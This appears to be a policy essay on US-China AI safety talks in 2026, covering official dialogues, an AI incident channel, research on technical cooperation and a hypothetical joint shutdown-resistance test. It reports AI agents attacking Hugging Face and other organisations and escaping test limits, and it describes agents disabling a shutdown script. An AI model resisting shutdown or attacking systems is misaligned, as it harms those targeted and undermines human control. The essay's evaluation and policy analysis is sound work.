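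Only officials took part in the 2024 dialogue in Geneva. According to Sheehan, China sent its foreign, science and industry ministries, its main economic planning body, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a result that AI Safety in China credits to the dialogue.

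When President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the two governments agreed to start talking again. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would settle on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

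On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans refused to discuss export controls on chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen.

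Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

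Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent then announced a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

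The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing practices. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips also remained open. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

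The incident channel may be the most practical result so far, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The summer's incidents show that the threshold will be hard to set. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also exceeded the limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. An American official could treat the Hugging Face attack as a domestic matter between two companies, while a Chinese official might want to know about it the same day in case similar agents attacked a site in China.

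### Whether researchers have a part

No public account of these talks mentions a working safety researcher. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade negotiators can agree to exchange testing practices, but they would need someone else to explain how to test whether an agent resists shutdown.

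For talks on testing and standards, Sheehan thinks the best Chinese counterpart would be the Cyberspace Administration of China and the bodies under it, including TC260, where he expects Zhou Bowen's new working group to become important. He was also told that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body he considers a logical leader for the whole delegation. If he's right, scientists at Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory are two steps away from the talks. But he also sees a recurring problem on the Chinese side, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and those with power often lack the experience or the wish to do so.

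Chinese companies have been even more reluctant. In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but some of China's leading technology companies would not meet them. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called this "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

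This case is not very informative about safety research. The commission's annual report helps Congress assess China's military and technological development, and its members arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so a company had little to gain from meeting them, whatever it thought about AI safety. In the same month, American delegates attended CnAISDA's private discussion of frontier safety in Shanghai. Chinese institutions will therefore still discuss safety with some Americans, but a lab engineer who wants to accept an invitation from an American body now has to explain an awkward precedent to the legal department.

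### Four risks of working together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of what the two countries could share. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum. None lists a Chinese institution, so the paper is a Western judgement about what rivals can safely do together.

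Such cooperation already exists. In 2017, Chinese researchers overtook British ones as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, and they remained so until at least 2022, the last full year in the data. Bias research therefore seems a poor guide to safety research as a whole, because in that field Americans write more with British colleagues. However, the data end before most of the growth in China's frontier safety field, and Americans write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

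Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, each side pursues an agreed goal separately. In collaboration, they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model. Collaboration usually exposes more information. Bucknall and colleagues then consider four risks.

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes models both safer and more useful. Even if everyone gains, the country that is behind may gain more, which the leader will mind. Some research also exposes secrets that have nothing to do with AI. For example, researchers may need to know where a country's networks are weak to estimate how much damage a model could do to them. A partner may also act in bad faith, perhaps by hiding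 a backdoor in software the two sides write together.

The authors apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how much computing a training run used | Inspectors notice other equipment; a partner hides a flaw in the checking tool | Check only agreed facts; publish the tool's code |
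| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push for rules that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | Someone uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Start with general testing software |
| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal how to get the best out of a model, or where a country is vulnerable | Choose less sensitive subjects; keep test data private |

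They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two.

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. If a lab says it trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, a good verification method shows only whether that is true. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that observers could see little beyond what the treaty allowed.

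But many of the tools barely exist. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, cannot yet handle language models, and methods for checking the use of computing hardware are at an early stage. The paper also assesses only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Even a perfect method for counting chips would not help a researcher in Shanghai learn why an honesty training technique failed at OpenAI.

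Evaluations are more useful to such a researcher, but harder to share. To find out the most a model can do, testers need elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step". It improved results so much that some developers now build it into their reasoning models' standing instructions. A tester who shares a new technique like that also shows a rival how to improve its product.

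### A shared test for loss of control

To see how much two sides would have to reveal, suppose Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI, the US government's testing body, agree on a shutdown test. An AI agent works on a long coding task on an isolated computer. Halfway through, it receives a message warning that a script, which it can edit, is about to switch it off. A run counts as resistance if the agent changes, deletes or disables the script.

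Each laboratory first runs the test 200 times on the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Suppose CAISI finds resistance in 80 runs (40%) and Shanghai in 50 (25%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large with the same model, so the two set-ups must differ. Perhaps one laboratory told the agent to finish the task whatever happened, or the Chinese version of the warning sounded less final. The testers can exchange complete records of these runs to find the difference, since anyone can download the model and the records contain no company's secrets. They repeat the test until their figures agree closely.

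Each laboratory then tests closed models from its own country. It reports the exact version, the number of runs, the share of runs in which the agent resisted, any guardrails in use, and how often the agent seemed to notice it was being tested. The companies do not share the weights, training data or safeguard designs.

Some of the tasks also have to stay secret. If developers know every task, they can train a model to pass those and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Each laboratory could share half of its tasks and hold back the rest. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tasks beforehand, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to show later that it hadn't swapped them for easier ones. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early work on secure environments that let people run a test without seeing its data, and on audits whose results outsiders can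 verify.

A low score can mean that the model is obedient or just not very capable. To tell the difference, the testers could ask the agent outright to disable the script.

| Hypothetical model | Disables the script unasked | Disables the script when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 95% |
| Model B | 5% | 20% |

Model B resists less often, but it also fails most of the time when it tries, so it's too early to call it safer. The second column reveals something about each model's abilities, but for a task as simple as editing a script, that is of almost no use to a rival. Such information would matter more in a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because a high score would show how far ahead the developer was, and testers would need their best elicitation techniques to get it.

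Each side would learn from the exchange how often the other's models resist shutdown, but not which training changes had made resistance rarer. A researcher in Shanghai who saw a very low rate would at least know that a fix exists.

### Recognising each other's results

Zhou Bowen wants countries to explore mutual recognition of test results, which would go further. A regulator would accept a result from an approved foreign laboratory instead of repeating the test, as countries already do for many electrical goods. A developer would save time and money by testing once for two markets, and the laboratories would have an ongoing reason to discuss their methods.

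China's content rules are one obstacle. No American regulator would require a pass on a test of "socialist core values" or accept one as evidence of safety. The two sides could recognise only the tests that both want, such as the shutdown test. It's also unclear which American requirement a Chinese result would satisfy, because the US government's review of models before release is nominally voluntary.

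Unequal access is harder to overcome. CAISI could repeat a Chinese test of V4 Pro, but the regional bans would stop Shanghai AI Laboratory from repeating an American test of Claude or GPT. A laboratory in a third country could test both sides' models, and Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has already worked with Chinese testers. The American companies could also give one approved Chinese laboratory limited access to repeat tests.

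Chinese experts would probably insist on something like that. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on evaluation methods, red-teaming and incident reports, but wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. AI Safety in China summarised her view alongside those of several other Chinese scholars. No American body seems to have publicly answered Zhou's proposal.

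### Does exchange help a rival?

People who favour sharing point out that AI accidents can cross borders. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

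Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy adds that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a broad agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, parallel exercises and communication about incidents. She wrote this in May, four months before the governments agreed to set up an incident channel.

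Unlike a lock on a bomb, some safety methods make the technology itself more powerful. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. An American who had shared that method with a rival purely as a safety measure would also have helped the rival build such products. Bessent told CNBC in November that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, anything that narrows the lead would weaken the defence.

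This is a good argument for keeping training methods and elicitation techniques private. It is a weaker argument against exchanging a definition of an incident or a shutdown test, which would add little to what a competent Chinese lab can already build. Bessent himself expects to exchange testing practices with China, so he evidently thinks some sharing is compatible with competition. A lead also doesn't protect a country from its own models, and most of the known escapes of summer 2026 involved American models.

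Exchange has helped other countries as well as China. A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models blocked the company from using them in its defence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model instead. An attacker could have downloaded the same model, so the episode shows that openness can help defenders, but not that it helps them more than attackers.

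Some Chinese scholars worry that safety talks will bring new restrictions instead of new knowledge. Cai warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for limiting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. She has a point, as researchers in China have already lost access to models, visas and conferences on security grounds. But governments seem likely to impose such limits whether or not they hold talks, and a list of safe subjects might protect the researchers who work on those subjects.

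Sheehan expects less from cooperation. He thinks the most important measures for now will be those each country takes at home for its own reasons, and he doubts that either will act because the other has promised to. He still favours exchanging methods for testing models for threats that cross borders. This seems the most realistic position, because both sides would get better tests without having to trust each other's promises.

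### The argument over pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China," but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

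Beijing mostly replied by attacking his motives. The foreign ministry was responding to this essay when it made its charge of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

This language rests on a serious argument. Under Amodei's plan, American labs would choose to slow down, while Chinese labs would have to because they couldn't buy the chips. A pause on those terms would preserve the American lead, and the chip controls could outlast the pause. Chinese officials would also have no reliable way to check that OpenAI had stopped training a stronger model. Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, made a related point at the Security Council when it warned against using safety as a means of "denial of technology".

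A defender of Amodei could answer that American labs can slow down only if they are ahead. If DeepSeek were two weeks behind, Anthropic would fear losing its position in any pause, so the chip controls would make caution possible. This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it gives a Chinese negotiator no reason to agree, because China would have to accept second place in return for lower risk.

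Verification would help more than reassurance. If inspectors could confirm how much computing each lab was using for training, Chinese officials would no longer have to take an American slowdown on trust. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Bucknall and colleagues include research on verification methods among the areas they consider suitable for rivals. Chinese and American scientists could begin this research before their governments agree on anything, though it would not settle the dispute over chips.

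Opposition to pacing also comes from the United States. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Gao Wen's remark in December that development is "paramount" is consistent with both of Trump's statements.

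Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks the two leaders could "create political space" without a formal agreement, just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen may have created a little of that space. A Fudan professor who wants to compare shutdown tests with an American laboratory can now cite Xi's call for coordination on AI safety when she asks her university for permission. Her American counterpart can cite Bessent's speech about exchanging testing practices, though he would also need legal advice on which of his methods he may describe.
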